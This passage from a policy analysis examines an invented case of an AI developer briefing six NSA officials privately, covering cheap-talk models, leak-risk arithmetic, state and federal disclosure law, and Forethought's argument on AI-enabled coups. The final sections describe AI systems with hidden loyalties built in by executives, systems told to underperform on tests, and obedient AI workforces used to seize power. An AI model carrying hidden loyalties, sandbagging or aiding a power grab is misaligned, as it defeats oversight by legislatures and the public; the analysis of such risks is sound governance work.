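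The testing centre seems to have stopped publishing its assessments of models partly because of this rivalry. In June, Cairncross and other officials told it to stop while the administration carried out the executive order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a *Wall Street Journal* story reprinted by Hindustan Times. Some officials saw this as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more say over testing. The centre kept testing models for the government, so officials still had results that the public could no longer see.

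Security agencies also have operational reasons for secrecy. A model that finds weaknesses in American systems can probably find them in foreign ones, and an agency that wants to exploit those weaknesses will not want the foreign systems' owners to hear about the model. Some officials wanted first access to new models without any power to block their release. That arrangement would suit an agency that wants to use the models, or to defend against them, better than one that wants to regulate them. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that a top NSA official said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but that its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part in the testing programme.

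An agency may also want to avoid hearings. A committee that doesn't know about the invented company's system can't ask the six officials why they let the company keep using it or what the NSA plans to do with it. No reporting from 2026 shows an official withholding a briefing for this reason, but the War Department's fear of a debate over the atomic bomb shows that officials can think this way.

The developer wants a powerful ally that will keep the information private, and the agency wants to know first, so both may keep quiet without ever agreeing to.

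### Cheap talk with two audiences

Even if the company tells the NSA that it has a powerful system, the NSA may not believe it. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) studies when a listener can trust such claims. Cheap talk is a statement that requires no sacrifice to make, does not bind the speaker and cannot be verified.

In the model, a speaker knows which of two things is true, and two listeners don't. Each listener must choose between two actions, one suited to each possibility. In the invented case, the company is the speaker, the agency and the committee are the listeners, and the system is either powerful or ordinary. The agency wants to support the company, and the committee wants to restrict it, only if the system is powerful.

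Let *v*₁ be the company's gain from the agency believing that a powerful system is powerful rather than ordinary, and *v*₂ its gain from the agency believing that an ordinary system is ordinary rather than powerful. Let *w*₁ and *w*₂ be the corresponding gains from the committee's beliefs. A negative gain means that the company would do better by lying. The agency can trust a private statement only if *v*₁ and *v*₂ are both at least zero, and the committee can trust one only if *w*₁ and *w*₂ are both at least zero. Both listeners hear a public statement, so the company adds its gains from the two together. They can trust the statement if *v*₁ + *w*₁ and *v*₂ + *w*₂ are both at least zero.

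The numbers in this table are invented. The first number in each pair is the gain from honesty if the system is powerful, and the second is the gain if it is ordinary.

| What the company wants from the agency | Agency in private | Committee in private | Both in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with security, needed only for a powerful system and then worth 10 | +10, +2: credible | −6, +6: not credible | +4, +8: credible |
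| The same help, but worth only 5 | +5, +2: credible | −6, +6: not credible | −1, +8: not credible |
| A contract, whatever the system can do | +10, −4: not credible | −6, +6: not credible | +4, +2: credible |

In the first row, the company would tell the committee in private that its system was ordinary, whether or not that was true. If it lied in public, it would lose the agency's help, so the committee can believe its public statements. Farrell and Gibbons call this one-sided discipline. In the second row, the restriction would hurt the company more than the agency's help would benefit it, so a company with a powerful system would publicly deny having one. It would tell the agency the truth in private, but the agency can't believe what it says when the committee is also listening. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion.

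The third row shows mutual discipline. The company is tempted to exaggerate the system's capabilities to the agency and understate them to the committee, so neither can trust what it says in private. They can trust what it tells them together, because it can't exaggerate to one and understate to the other in the same statement.

In the model, a company can also be credible everywhere or nowhere. If it would be honest with each listener in private, it would also be honest in public, but the reverse is not always true. This rule depends on having only two possible truths. With three, McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, found cases in which the sender could convey information in private although no public statement was credible.

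A company that could be honest in public may still prefer to stay silent. Suppose the agency already funds the company because it hopes the company's systems are powerful, and the committee leaves the company alone because it assumes they are ordinary. In the third row, a company with a powerful system gets 4 by speaking publicly and 10 by staying silent. Farrell and Gibbons expect a speaker in this position to refuse to make public statements, although it might make meaningless ones in private.

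In later work, whether a speaker gains from talking to listeners privately depends on how many of them she needs. In *Going Public* (2026), a chairperson who must win a committee's vote gains nothing from being able to tell members different things in private. But Salcedo's *Persuading part of an audience* (2019) found that a speaker who needs only some listeners can gain credibility by telling them the truth and lying to others. A developer that wants Congress to pass a bill is more like the chairperson, while one that needs only the NSA's support is closer to Salcedo's speaker.

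There is also some laboratory evidence that adding a second audience changes communication between a speaker and the first audience (Battaglini and Makarov, *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*).

### When selective disclosure pays

In the next example, which is also invented, everyone believes the company, and it has to decide whether telling only the agency is worth the risk of getting caught.

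The agency's support is worth 10 to the company. An informed legislature would impose restrictions, and the company would lose 6 as a result. If the company conceals the system from the legislature and somebody exposes the concealment, it loses 20 from the scandal and any penalties. Telling both yields 10 − 6 = 4. Telling only the agency yields 10 − 20*p*, where *p* is the probability of exposure. Telling only the agency is better for the company if 10 − 20*p* is greater than 4, which means *p* must be below 30%.

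Suppose each person who knows the secret has a 0.2% chance of leaking it each year. This figure is an assumption, not an estimate from real leaks. If *n* people keep the secret for *t* years, and each decides independently, the probability that at least one leaks is

*p* = 1 − 0.998^(*n* × *t*)

With 50 people over two years, *p* is about 18% and the payoff from selective disclosure is about 6.4. With 200 people, *p* is about 55% and the payoff falls to about −1. With 50 people, *p* would pass the 30% mark after about three and a half years, so the company might plan to tell Congress before then.

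Most of the 50 would be the company's own staff. If six of them are NSA officials, telling the agency raises the risk only from about 16% to 18%.

Changes in law or politics could alter the choice. Each row below changes one thing from the original case of 50 people over two years.

| Change | Tell both | Tell only the agency | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6.4 | Agency only |
| Protection for whistleblowers doubles the leak rate to 0.4% | 4 | 3.4 | Both |
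| New penalties raise the cost of exposure to 40 | 4 | 2.7 | Both |
| Congress offers lighter rules to companies that disclose, costing 2 | 8 | 6.4 | Both |
| Immunity cuts the cost of exposure to 10 | 4 | 8.2 | Agency only |
| A stricter Congress imposes rules that cost 9 | 1 | 6.4 | Agency only |
| The agency withdraws its support if the company tells Congress | −6 | 6.4 | Agency only |

A stricter Congress makes concealment more attractive unless Congress also gets better at uncovering it. The Democratic majorities that take over in January could therefore push companies either way, since they may write tougher rules but will also have subpoena power. The last row shows how much power the agency has. If the agency supports the company only if it stays silent, but does not punish it for other people's leaks, selective disclosure is better for the company than telling both the agency and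 Congress unless the chance of exposure is above 80%.

The formula treats leaks as independent, but they are often linked. A reporter with one source looks for a second, and colleagues who share a grievance may talk at about the same time. Shared loyalty can also keep a large group quiet. If all 200 people would either talk or stay silent together, adding more people like them would not increase the risk.

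This analysis also leaves out conscience. Some executives would tell Congress even if it cost them money, and an employee is probably more likely to leak a secret that frightens them. The 0.2% rate might therefore be too low for the systems that matter most.

The company may also lose control over the officials it tells. They could pass the information to the White House, demand a pause in research, or use the system in ways the company opposes. The agency's support would then be worth less than 10, whether or not Congress also knew, and the company might do best to tell nobody.

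### Hearing only one side

In the April briefing, the six officials hear the company's account of its own system. The executives choose which tests to describe and which version to demonstrate, and no rival, critic or outside scientist is there to challenge them. The officials may overrate the system if the company wants a contract, or underestimate its dangers if the company fears restrictions. They would do well to ask what they should infer from being told privately something the company could have said in public, a question Farrell and Gibbons left open.

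When Anthropic announced Mythos, some industry experts suspected a marketing ploy. Sacks, a frequent critic of the company, asked whether the announcement was a tactic but decided the danger was probably real, because models that are better at coding should also be better at finding bugs. His reasoning was sensible, but he had not tested the model. The British government's AI Security Institute did test it, and found that it was a "step up" from earlier models and could exploit poorly defended systems. This finding supported Anthropic's warning and was more specific about what the model could do.

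In the contract example, the agency could not trust a private claim because a company with an ordinary system gained 4 by boasting. If the agency tests the system before signing anything, such a company gains nothing by boasting, so the agency can believe an honest claim.

This works only if the testers are independent and have enough access. La Nación notes that AI companies can limit what outside evaluators see and can stop using them. The White House's request to hold models back from British testers, reported by Deccan Chronicle, would also have removed an independent check, at least for a time.

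Tests also inform only the people who see the results. If the NSA examined the invented company's system thoroughly, the six officials would no longer have to rely on the executives. But a committee that later asked about the system would hear the NSA's account, and the NSA has its own reasons to leave things out.

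## Must the officials who are told inform anyone else?

Officials usually don't have to inform anyone else, at least at first. As of December 2026, no American law requires a federal official to pass on what a company has said about an AI system just because the official has heard it. Companies must send certain reports to state governments, and federal agencies must tell certain members of Congress about some of their activities. The invented company's April briefing is mostly outside both sets of rules.

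### What developers must tell the states

Keith (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, that states were still acting without a comprehensive federal law. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs and some safety tests to the Commerce Department, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

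The most important duties now in force are in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use, normally every three months. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must contribute in one of three ways: by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or by escaping control.

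That list does not include being very good at AI research. If the invented company has studied whether its system might escape control, it must send California a summary of the study. If it has measured only how much faster its research now goes, it may not have to send anything. LawAI's *How Should AI Companies Approach Internal Use Reporting Under SB 53?*, an explainer for companies' technical staff, notes that the duty covers every such risk assessment that somebody performs, including those the company never promised to do. But the Act does not specify what a summary must contain, so a vague one would satisfy it.

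This gives a company a small reason to assess less. SB 53 partly corrects for that, because it requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage the risks of internal use and penalises them if they break it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is not much to a company of this size.

State legislators will probably not see the internal-use summaries. The office must restrict access to staff with a "specific need to know", and the public cannot obtain the summaries under California's records law. The Act allows the office and the state's Attorney General to send the Legislature reports of serious incidents and reports from whistleblowers. It gives no such permission for the summaries, but it doesn't forbid sharing them. From January 2027 the Legislature will receive an annual report of anonymised and combined information about incidents.

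Incident reports will not fill the gap because few events qualify. The definition requires death, injury, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. LawAI thinks even the Hugging Face breach probably did not qualify.

The invented company might accidentally trigger a duty to inform the public. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a report on a new model when it "deploys" the model, which means making it available to a third party for use. Providing it mainly for evaluation does not count, so the company could let the NSA test the system without publishing a report. But if the company gave the six officials accounts for their daily work, the agency would look very much like a third party using the model. No court has tested this reading of "deploys". The company could remove anything from the report that endangered national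 security, but it would have to describe the kind of information it had removed and explain why, as far as security allowed.

SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A secrecy clause in an NSA contract might therefore override the company's duty under the California law, but an official's request at the end of a meeting would not.

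### New York and Illinois

Laws in two more states, New York and Illinois, take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's RAISE Act uses the same computing-power and revenue thresholds as California's law, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The details of it below come from the amending bill as introduced, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Illinois's law is SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

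| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives internal-use summaries | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Express power to pass the summaries on | None | Yes, to other government bodies | None |
| Available through a public records request | No | No | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
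| First annual report to legislators | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

New York's law gives information the best chance of reaching the rest of government. The office that receives the summaries may share them with other government bodies, and nothing in the law excludes a legislative committee or a federal agency. The office must also send its annual report to the leaders of both parties in each chamber of the legislature. It can make rules that require further reporting, so it could ask for the details that California's law leaves out. However, the law covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, so New York officials may never learn of the invented company's system if the company keeps it inside a Californian office.

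From 2028, Illinois will require each large developer to hire an outside auditor every year to check that it is complying, and to show the auditor whatever the audit reasonably requires, without redactions. State officials are entitled only to a redacted copy of the audit report, so the auditor, whom the company pays, could know more than the state does.

The federal government may weaken these laws. Trump has told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but the administration's attempts to override them have not included a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The main House bill would originally have stopped states from adding duties on risk disclosure, audits and incidents. Stronger state laws would survive under changes that one of the bill's sponsors outlined in November, according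 to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, sets a threshold a tenth of the American one. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model meets or will meet the threshold, and the Commission publishes a list of such models. Article 55 requires the developer to assess the risks and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. Articles 91 and 92 let the Commission demand documents and test the model.

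Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the officials who receive this material to keep it confidential, and the Act gives members of the European Parliament no right to read it. Only the Commission, the EU's executive, gets the full account.

The Act mainly concerns models that a company places on the European market. Article 2 excludes research and development before that point, as well as systems used only for military or national security purposes. The hypothetical company uses its system in its own American offices, so it probably owes the Commission nothing until it plans a European release. A company's obligations are less clear if it sells Europeans a service that depends heavily on an internal model.

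### What an agency must tell the intelligence committees

Executive Order 14409 does not settle whether Congress hears what the NSA has heard from the company, so the answer depends on federal statutes.

The main statute is the National Security Act of 1947, as amended. Section 501 (50 U.S.C. § 3091) makes the president responsible for keeping the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of the country's intelligence activities. Section 502 (50 U.S.C. § 3092) puts a similar duty on the heads of the agencies. Congress had used the same phrase in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 to define what the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was entitled to be told.

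The duty covers significant intelligence activities that an agency is carrying out or expects to carry out. But the Act does not define an intelligence activity in general terms, and listening to a company describe its own product seems unlikely to be one. At the time of the April briefing, the NSA has not spied on anybody, spent anything or decided to do anything, so its lawyers could reasonably conclude that it has nothing to report yet.

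Members of the committees might reasonably disagree. If the system could break into foreign networks, the agency must have started thinking about using it almost at once, and at some point that use becomes an "anticipated" activity. The agency is the first to judge when that point has come, and the committees cannot dispute a judgment they don't know about. Directive 112 from the Director of National Intelligence also tells agencies to notify Congress of new collection techniques that depart significantly from earlier ones.

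Agencies have used the gap before. In June 2009 Leon Panetta, the CIA's new director, told the committees about a plan to kill or capture leaders of al-Qaeda, a day after he learned of it himself. The agency had worked on the plan intermittently since 2001. Some former officials argued that the CIA had not needed to report it because it had never become fully operational. Committee members were angry and thought the CIA should have told them, given that the planning had gone on for nearly eight years.

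Section 502 has two other weaknesses. Agencies must inform the committees only as far as "due regard" for protecting intelligence sources, methods and other exceptionally sensitive matters allows, and the Act sets no penalty for failing to inform them. But agencies must also supply any information about intelligence activities that either committee requests, so a committee that knows what to ask for is much better placed than one that waits to be notified.

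No statute clearly requires the six officials to tell the president's staff, either. Under 50 U.S.C. § 3024, the Director of National Intelligence has a right to see national intelligence that the agencies collect, but a sales presentation may not count as intelligence.

### Covert action and the Gang of Eight

Section 503 (50 U.S.C. § 3093) has stricter rules for covert action, which is activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the American government's role. Spying to gather information does not count as covert action. If the NSA used the company's system to read a foreign ministry's mail, it would have to inform the committees under section 502. If the CIA secretly used it to wreck the same ministry's computers, section 503 would probably apply.

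The president must approve a covert action in a written document called a finding, which must specify whether any third party will take a significant part. Government contractors do not count as third parties, so the finding need not mention a company that supplies its system under contract. The president ordinarily reports the finding to both congressional intelligence committees before the action begins.

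In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", the president may report a covert action finding to the Gang of Eight instead of the full intelligence committees. The eight are the Speaker and minority leader of the House, the majority and minority leaders of the Senate, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. Since 2010 the president has had to tell the other committee members that a limited notification took place and describe its subject in general terms. After 180 days the president must either let them see the finding or explain again why they cannot. A president can also delay telling anyone in Congress, but must then inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and give reasons. Presidents and legislators have long disagreed about how much time that allows.

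Section 503 allows limited notice only for covert action, but presidents have used it more widely. For example, the Bush administration told only a few congressional leaders about Stellar Wind, which was a programme for collecting intelligence. In January 2006 the Congressional Research Service, which advises legislators, concluded that this appeared inconsistent with the law. The administration faced no consequences, partly because the leaders had accepted the briefings on those terms. If the NSA told only the Gang of Eight about the invented company's system, it would be following a custom with little basis in the statute, although it would still be telling them more than the law clearly requires.

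### Special access programmes

The Defense Department can restrict a project further by making it a special access programme. Under 10 U.S.C. § 119, it must notify the congressional armed services and appropriations committees, then wait 30 days before starting one. It must also send them annual reports on each programme and its budget.

The Secretary of Defense may waive part of the reporting for a programme if including the information would harm national security. The secretary then gives that information, with a justification, only to the chair and senior minority member of each committee, usually orally. There are two such committees in each chamber, so eight legislators are told, most of whom are not in the Gang of Eight. These eight and the Gang of Eight may therefore know different secrets about the same AI system without being free to compare them.

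Intelligence agencies call their equivalents controlled access programmes. Under section 501A of the National Security Act (50 U.S.C. § 3091a), an agency may not set one up until it has notified the responsible committees and congressional leaders.

All these rules concern what the government does. The table below continues the invented story and shows when each would first apply.

| What the government does | Does it have to tell Congress? | Who hears |
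|---|---|---|
| April: the NSA listens to the executives | Probably not | Nobody |
| May: it tests the system to protect its own networks | Doubtful, since defence may not be an intelligence activity | Perhaps nobody |
| June: it starts using the system to spy abroad | Yes, if the activity is significant | Both intelligence committees |
| July: it creates a controlled access programme around the system | Yes, beforehand | The responsible committees and congressional leaders |
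| August: the Pentagon starts a waived special access programme | Yes, 30 days beforehand | Eight senior members of the defence committees |
| September: the president approves secret sabotage with the system | Yes, normally beforehand | Both intelligence committees, or the Gang of Eight |
| October: military hackers use it in a sensitive operation | Yes, within 48 hours, under 10 U.S.C. § 395 | The armed services and appropriations committees |

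Spending might alert Congress sooner. Section 504 of the National Security Act, at 50 U.S.C. § 3094, generally allows agencies to spend money on intelligence only if Congress has authorised it. But the committees approve large programmes, not each purchase. A $20 million contract for "advanced analytic software" could be funded through one of these programmes without drawing attention, as the atomic bomb was funded under "expediting production".

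Even in October, legislators might learn little about the company from the notices. A notice of a cyber operation has to describe the operation, but it can leave out that the company uses the same system to do most of its own research, which was the important fact in April.

### Rules that keep the information in

Other laws discourage officials from sharing what they know with outsiders. The Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. § 1905, makes it a crime for a federal employee to reveal a company's trade secrets without legal authority. An employee convicted under it must be dismissed and can be imprisoned for up to a year.

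A member of the public could request records of the briefing under the Freedom of Information Act, 5 U.S.C. § 552, but several of the Act's exemptions fit such records. Exemption 1 covers classified information, and Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that business information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Most developers would say that almost everything in the briefing meets that description. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, and a 1959 law, now at 50 U.S.C. § 3605, protects nearly everything about the NSA's activities.

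A case from 2012 closely resembles the April briefing. After Google announced in January 2010 that hackers had attacked it, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, asked the NSA for its communications with the company. The NSA refused to confirm or deny that it had any. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal because even a message Google had sent unprompted could reveal something about the agency's work. A company that contacts the NSA on its own initiative can therefore expect the agency to keep both the contact and its contents secret.

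The Freedom of Information Act's exemptions do not apply to Congress, because the Act is "not authority to withhold information from Congress". The Justice Department reads this as covering committees but not members who ask on their own. Committees have also long obtained trade secrets from agencies and companies. An agency that tells a committee chair it cannot share a company's secrets usually could share them but prefers not to.

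Another exemption might help a company keep a secret from its shareholders' accountants. Companies with publicly traded shares must keep accurate books and adequate financial controls. Section 13(b)(3) of the Securities Exchange Act, at 15 U.S.C. § 78m, lifts those duties where a company cooperates with an agency head on a national security matter, provided the agency head has issued a specific written directive under the president's authority. Each directive expires after a year unless renewed.

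This exemption is much narrower than it sounds. A company could use a directive to disguise payments for a secret project in its accounts, but not to lie to investors about its business. A conversation with six officials is not a directive, and a privately held company usually doesn't have the accounting duties that a directive lifts. Every October, agency heads must also send Congress's intelligence committees a summary of the directives in force over the past year, so a company that asked for this protection would make Congress more likely to hear about the project.

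### Why a court may never hear the case

Courts can order companies and agencies to produce evidence, but only after someone sues. In federal court, that person needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Wanting the government to behave lawfully is not enough. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists challenged a surveillance law because they believed the government was probably intercepting their calls to foreign contacts. The Supreme Court ruled against them 5–4 because they could not show that interception was "certainly impending".

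It is hard to identify anyone the April briefing injures. A citizen who has never heard of the system cannot show an injury from it. A rival that lost a contract because of the briefing might, but it would have to find out why it lost. Individual legislators rarely have standing either, because the Supreme Court held in *Raines v. Byrd* (1997) that members could not sue merely because a law had reduced their institution's power. The three state AI laws do not help, because they leave collecting penalties to officials.

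A plaintiff who establishes standing may still face the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of a case if revealing it would endanger national security. The head of the department concerned must personally consider the matter before formally claiming the privilege. A company cannot claim it, but the government can join a case against a company and claim it.

The Supreme Court set out the modern rule in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). An Air Force bomber carrying secret electronic equipment had crashed in Georgia in 1948, and the widows of three civilians on board asked for the accident report. The government said the report would reveal secrets, and the Court accepted this and chose not to read the report. In 2000, the daughter of one of the dead men found a declassified copy, which described poor maintenance and contained little about the equipment.

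Standing and the state secrets privilege can together block a lawsuit. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that Stellar Wind's wiretapping was unconstitutional. An appeals court threw out her decision the next year because the plaintiffs could not prove that the NSA had listened to them, and the evidence that might have proved it was a state secret. Customers had a stronger case for standing in their suits against the telephone companies, but those suits ended after Congress gave the companies immunity in 2008.

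### Does telling one official protect the company?

The invented company needs no protection for most of what it has done, because keeping a trade secret from Congress is not an offence. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1001, it would be an offence to lie deliberately to the agency or to a congressional investigation about something important. The executives therefore risk a penalty for lying, unlike the speaker in Farrell and Gibbons's cheap-talk model, but they can still choose what to leave out.

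The question matters if the company has broken a particular rule and an official told it not to worry. The leading case began in 1945, when the Merrill brothers, who farmed in Idaho, told a local committee acting for the Federal Crop Insurance Corporation that they were sowing spring wheat on 400 acres where winter wheat had failed. The committee said the government would insure the crop, but a federal regulation excluded reseeded land. A drought then destroyed the wheat.

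In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), the Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that the government did not have to pay the Merrills, who were farmers. The Court held that anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that an official lacks the authority he appears to have. Justice Robert Jackson, dissenting, thought it absurd to expect farmers to read the Federal Register. An AI developer with a large legal department would get less sympathy than the Merrills did.

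In criminal cases, by contrast, a defendant can sometimes argue that it reasonably relied on official advice that its conduct was legal. In a 1973 case about a chemical company that had discharged waste into a river, the Supreme Court held that the company should have had a chance to show that the Army Corps of Engineers' regulations had misled it. The advice must normally come from officials responsible for the law in question. The NSA does not enforce export controls, competition law or SB 53, so its officials' opinions about those laws would do little to support this defence. SB 53's penalties are also civil, and this is a defence to criminal charges.

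One court was more lenient in a national security case. In 1971 Howard Hunt, who worked at the White House, recruited Bernard Barker and Eugenio Martinez to break into the office of a psychiatrist whose patient had leaked the Pentagon Papers. A federal appeals court reversed their convictions in 1976 because a jury might have found that they reasonably believed Hunt had the authority to order the break-in. Later courts have mostly required that the official actually have the authority. An executive who broke the law on a private assurance from one of the six would be taking a considerable risk.

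If the agency promised something in return for the company's silence, the company might not be able to enforce that promise. In *Totten v. United States* (1876), the estate of a man who said Abraham Lincoln had hired him as a spy sued for his unpaid wages. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because hearing it would itself expose a secret contract.

Sharing information can also create legal risks. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned its clients in June that someone might later subpoena the data on software flaws they give to the cybersecurity clearinghouse set up under the executive order. A 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information may protect some of what companies contribute, but the firm advised them to check that it covers each exchange. The law probably would not cover a general account of an unreleased system's research ability.

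So the briefing gives the company an argument for leniency, but it does not make an illegal act legal. The company could tell a judge or regulator that it acted openly towards responsible officials, which might reduce a penalty or discourage a prosecutor.

### What Congress can do

A congressional committee can subpoena documents and witnesses for any valid legislative purpose, so Congress does not have to wait for anyone to volunteer information. Deciding whether to regulate frontier AI is plainly such a purpose. Lau and colleagues report that after the November elections, Senator Ed Markey joked that Democrats would be printing so many subpoenas they would have to plant new forests.

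Congress can enforce subpoenas more easily against companies than against agencies. A person who defies a subpoena can be prosecuted for contempt under 2 U.S.C. § 192, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. It declined when the House held Attorneys General Eric Holder and William Barr in contempt. Under 28 U.S.C. § 1365, the Senate can go to court to enforce a subpoena against a private company, but the statute does not cover federal officials acting in their official capacity. A committee that wanted to know about the April briefing would therefore do better to start with the executives than with the six officials.

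The administration might still intervene. In 1976 a House subcommittee subpoenaed letters in which the FBI had asked AT&T, then the national telephone company, to help with wiretaps. AT&T was willing to hand them over, but the Justice Department sued to stop it, citing national security. A federal appeals court refused to hold that either the president or Congress had absolute power over the letters. It told the two sides to negotiate and later set a procedure for the subcommittee's staff to examine a sample. Congress can probably get some information in such a dispute, but it may take a year or two, and an AI system could be well out of date by then.

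Congress could also pass a law requiring developers to tell it about powerful systems directly. The bill would need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. The Democrats will be well short of both numbers.

Congress can use its control of spending to get answers, because an agency cannot spend money that Congress has not approved. Either chamber can refuse to pass a budget until the agency answers its questions, and the president cannot veto a refusal. Congress can also withhold a small part of a budget to press for information. In the defence act of December 2025, it withheld a quarter of the Defense Secretary's travel money until he gave the committees unedited video of strikes on boats.

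A single legislator who knows the secret can reveal it in an official proceeding without being prosecuted, because the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects what members say there. Senator Mike Gravel relied on this protection in 1971 when he read from the Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee meeting. Members do this very rarely, because their colleagues can punish them and they can expect to be told fewer secrets afterwards.

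All of this is easier if Congress suspects something. In January the new chair of an intelligence committee could ask the NSA's director whether any developer has told the agency about an unannounced system. The director could decline to answer, arguing that the April briefing was not an intelligence activity, but he could not safely say no.

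## Is it safer or more dangerous when only a few officials know?

The law mostly allows the six NSA officials to keep their knowledge of the hypothetical company's system to themselves, but that does not make it wise. If only a few people know about a powerful AI system, they could misuse it or misjudge its risks. But each additional person they tell might let dangerous information reach criminals or foreign spies.

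### How a small group could use AI to seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the fullest argument about misuse in their report on AI-enabled coups, published in April 2025 by the research organisation Forethought. They start from the fact that even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. AI systems that could do all of these people's work would end that dependence. The report concerns systems that surpass the best human experts at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, with capabilities "far beyond those we see today".

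One danger that doesn't depend on secrecy is an AI workforce that obeys a single leader. Suppose a government buys robots to replace soldiers during a military crisis, and the president insists, as commander-in-chief, that they follow his orders. The designers train the robots to obey both him and the law, but never settle which comes first. If he then ordered the robots to clear out the legislature, they might do it, even though human soldiers might refuse.

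AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else. A chief executive could tell the systems that do a company's research to build such a loyalty into the next generation, which would build it into the one after that. The military might then buy a descendant of these systems, test it and find nothing wrong. In 2025 researchers could train a model to hide its intentions, but only crudely, and testers could easily catch it. A hidden loyalty would be easier to build at the invented company because its system does most of the research itself, so few people would see what it changed.

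Selective disclosure most directly affects exclusive access. Forethought expects that fewer companies will be able to afford frontier AI as its cost rises, and that fewer people inside each company will need the strongest systems once AI has replaced human researchers. By 2030 one company might be able to run millions of copies of such a system, all working for a handful of executives or officials. People who don't know the system exists can't ask to use it, prepare defences against it or pass a law about it. Its owners might also instruct it to do badly on tests so that outsiders underestimate it.

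### What knowledge alone would allow

Suppose the company briefs the president instead of the six NSA officials, and he wants to escape the control of Congress and the courts. The steps below mostly follow one of Forethought's scenarios.

| What the president does | What he needs besides knowledge |
|---|---|
| Makes plans for the system while Congress is unaware of it | Nothing |
| Uses the full version while his opponents have nothing as good | The company's consent or a legal power over it, a great deal of computing power, and a lead over rival developers |
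| Gets advice on winning elections, exploiting gaps in the law and prosecuting opponents selectively | A system better at politics than the best human strategists |
| Replaces officials who might refuse his orders with AI systems that obey him | Money, legal authority and time to install them |
| Launches a cyberattack, blames a foreign power and declares an emergency | Superhuman hacking ability, and people who believe his account |
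| Ignores the courts and dissolves the legislature | Armed forces that obey him or stand aside |

Knowing about the system gives the president a head start (the first row), because Congress can't object to a plan it hasn't heard about. To get any further, he has to use or control the system. Forethought thinks that a head of state might get access by citing national security and that the company's employees would find it hard to stop him.

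Davidson said in August 2025, in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP, that it was "a lot less clear" whether a leader with exclusive use of an AI system could stage a coup without first getting loyal AI systems into the government and the armed forces. He thought the leader would mainly ask the system how to get them there. Without them, the leader would need something like an automated factory that built new weapons in secret, and Davidson accepted that this relied on "sci-fi-esque claims" about future AI. He also thought that AI was already surprisingly persuasive but would take longer to become good at strategy. A political plan may take years to succeed or fail, so developers can't check it automatically as they can a program or a proof.

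The last step may require fewer troops than expected. Naunihal Singh argues in his book *Seizing Power* that soldiers mostly want to end up on the winning side, so plotters succeed by convincing them that everyone else has already joined. This is why plotters often capture radio stations. In another of Forethought's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and the plotters hack it to tell all of them at once that the coup has the military's support.

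An agency has less formal power than a president, so it could more plausibly weaken one check on its power than take over the government. If the six officials alone could use a system that was very good at hacking, they could read the email of the committee that oversees them and find out what its members suspected. CIA employees have already done something similar with ordinary tools. In 2014 the agency's inspector general found that five of them had improperly gained access to computers that Senate staff were using to investigate the CIA's treatment of prisoners.

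After the April briefing, the company's executives can misuse the system much more easily than anyone at the NSA can. Davidson pointed out that a company has exclusive access to its own systems by default, while a head of state would have to intervene heavily in their development to get such access. The six officials might act as a check on the executives if they were willing to tell someone what they knew.

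### Replies to the coup argument

AXRP host Daniel Filan asked why other people wouldn't use powerful AI to stop the plotters. They could if their AI were nearly as good. In 2026 no developer was known to have a long lead, since OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reportedly had "Mythos-like" ability less than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos. Forethought answers that a lead of a few months could become enormous once AI speeds up AI research. That is only a forecast, but outsiders can't check it if companies hide the systems that do the research.

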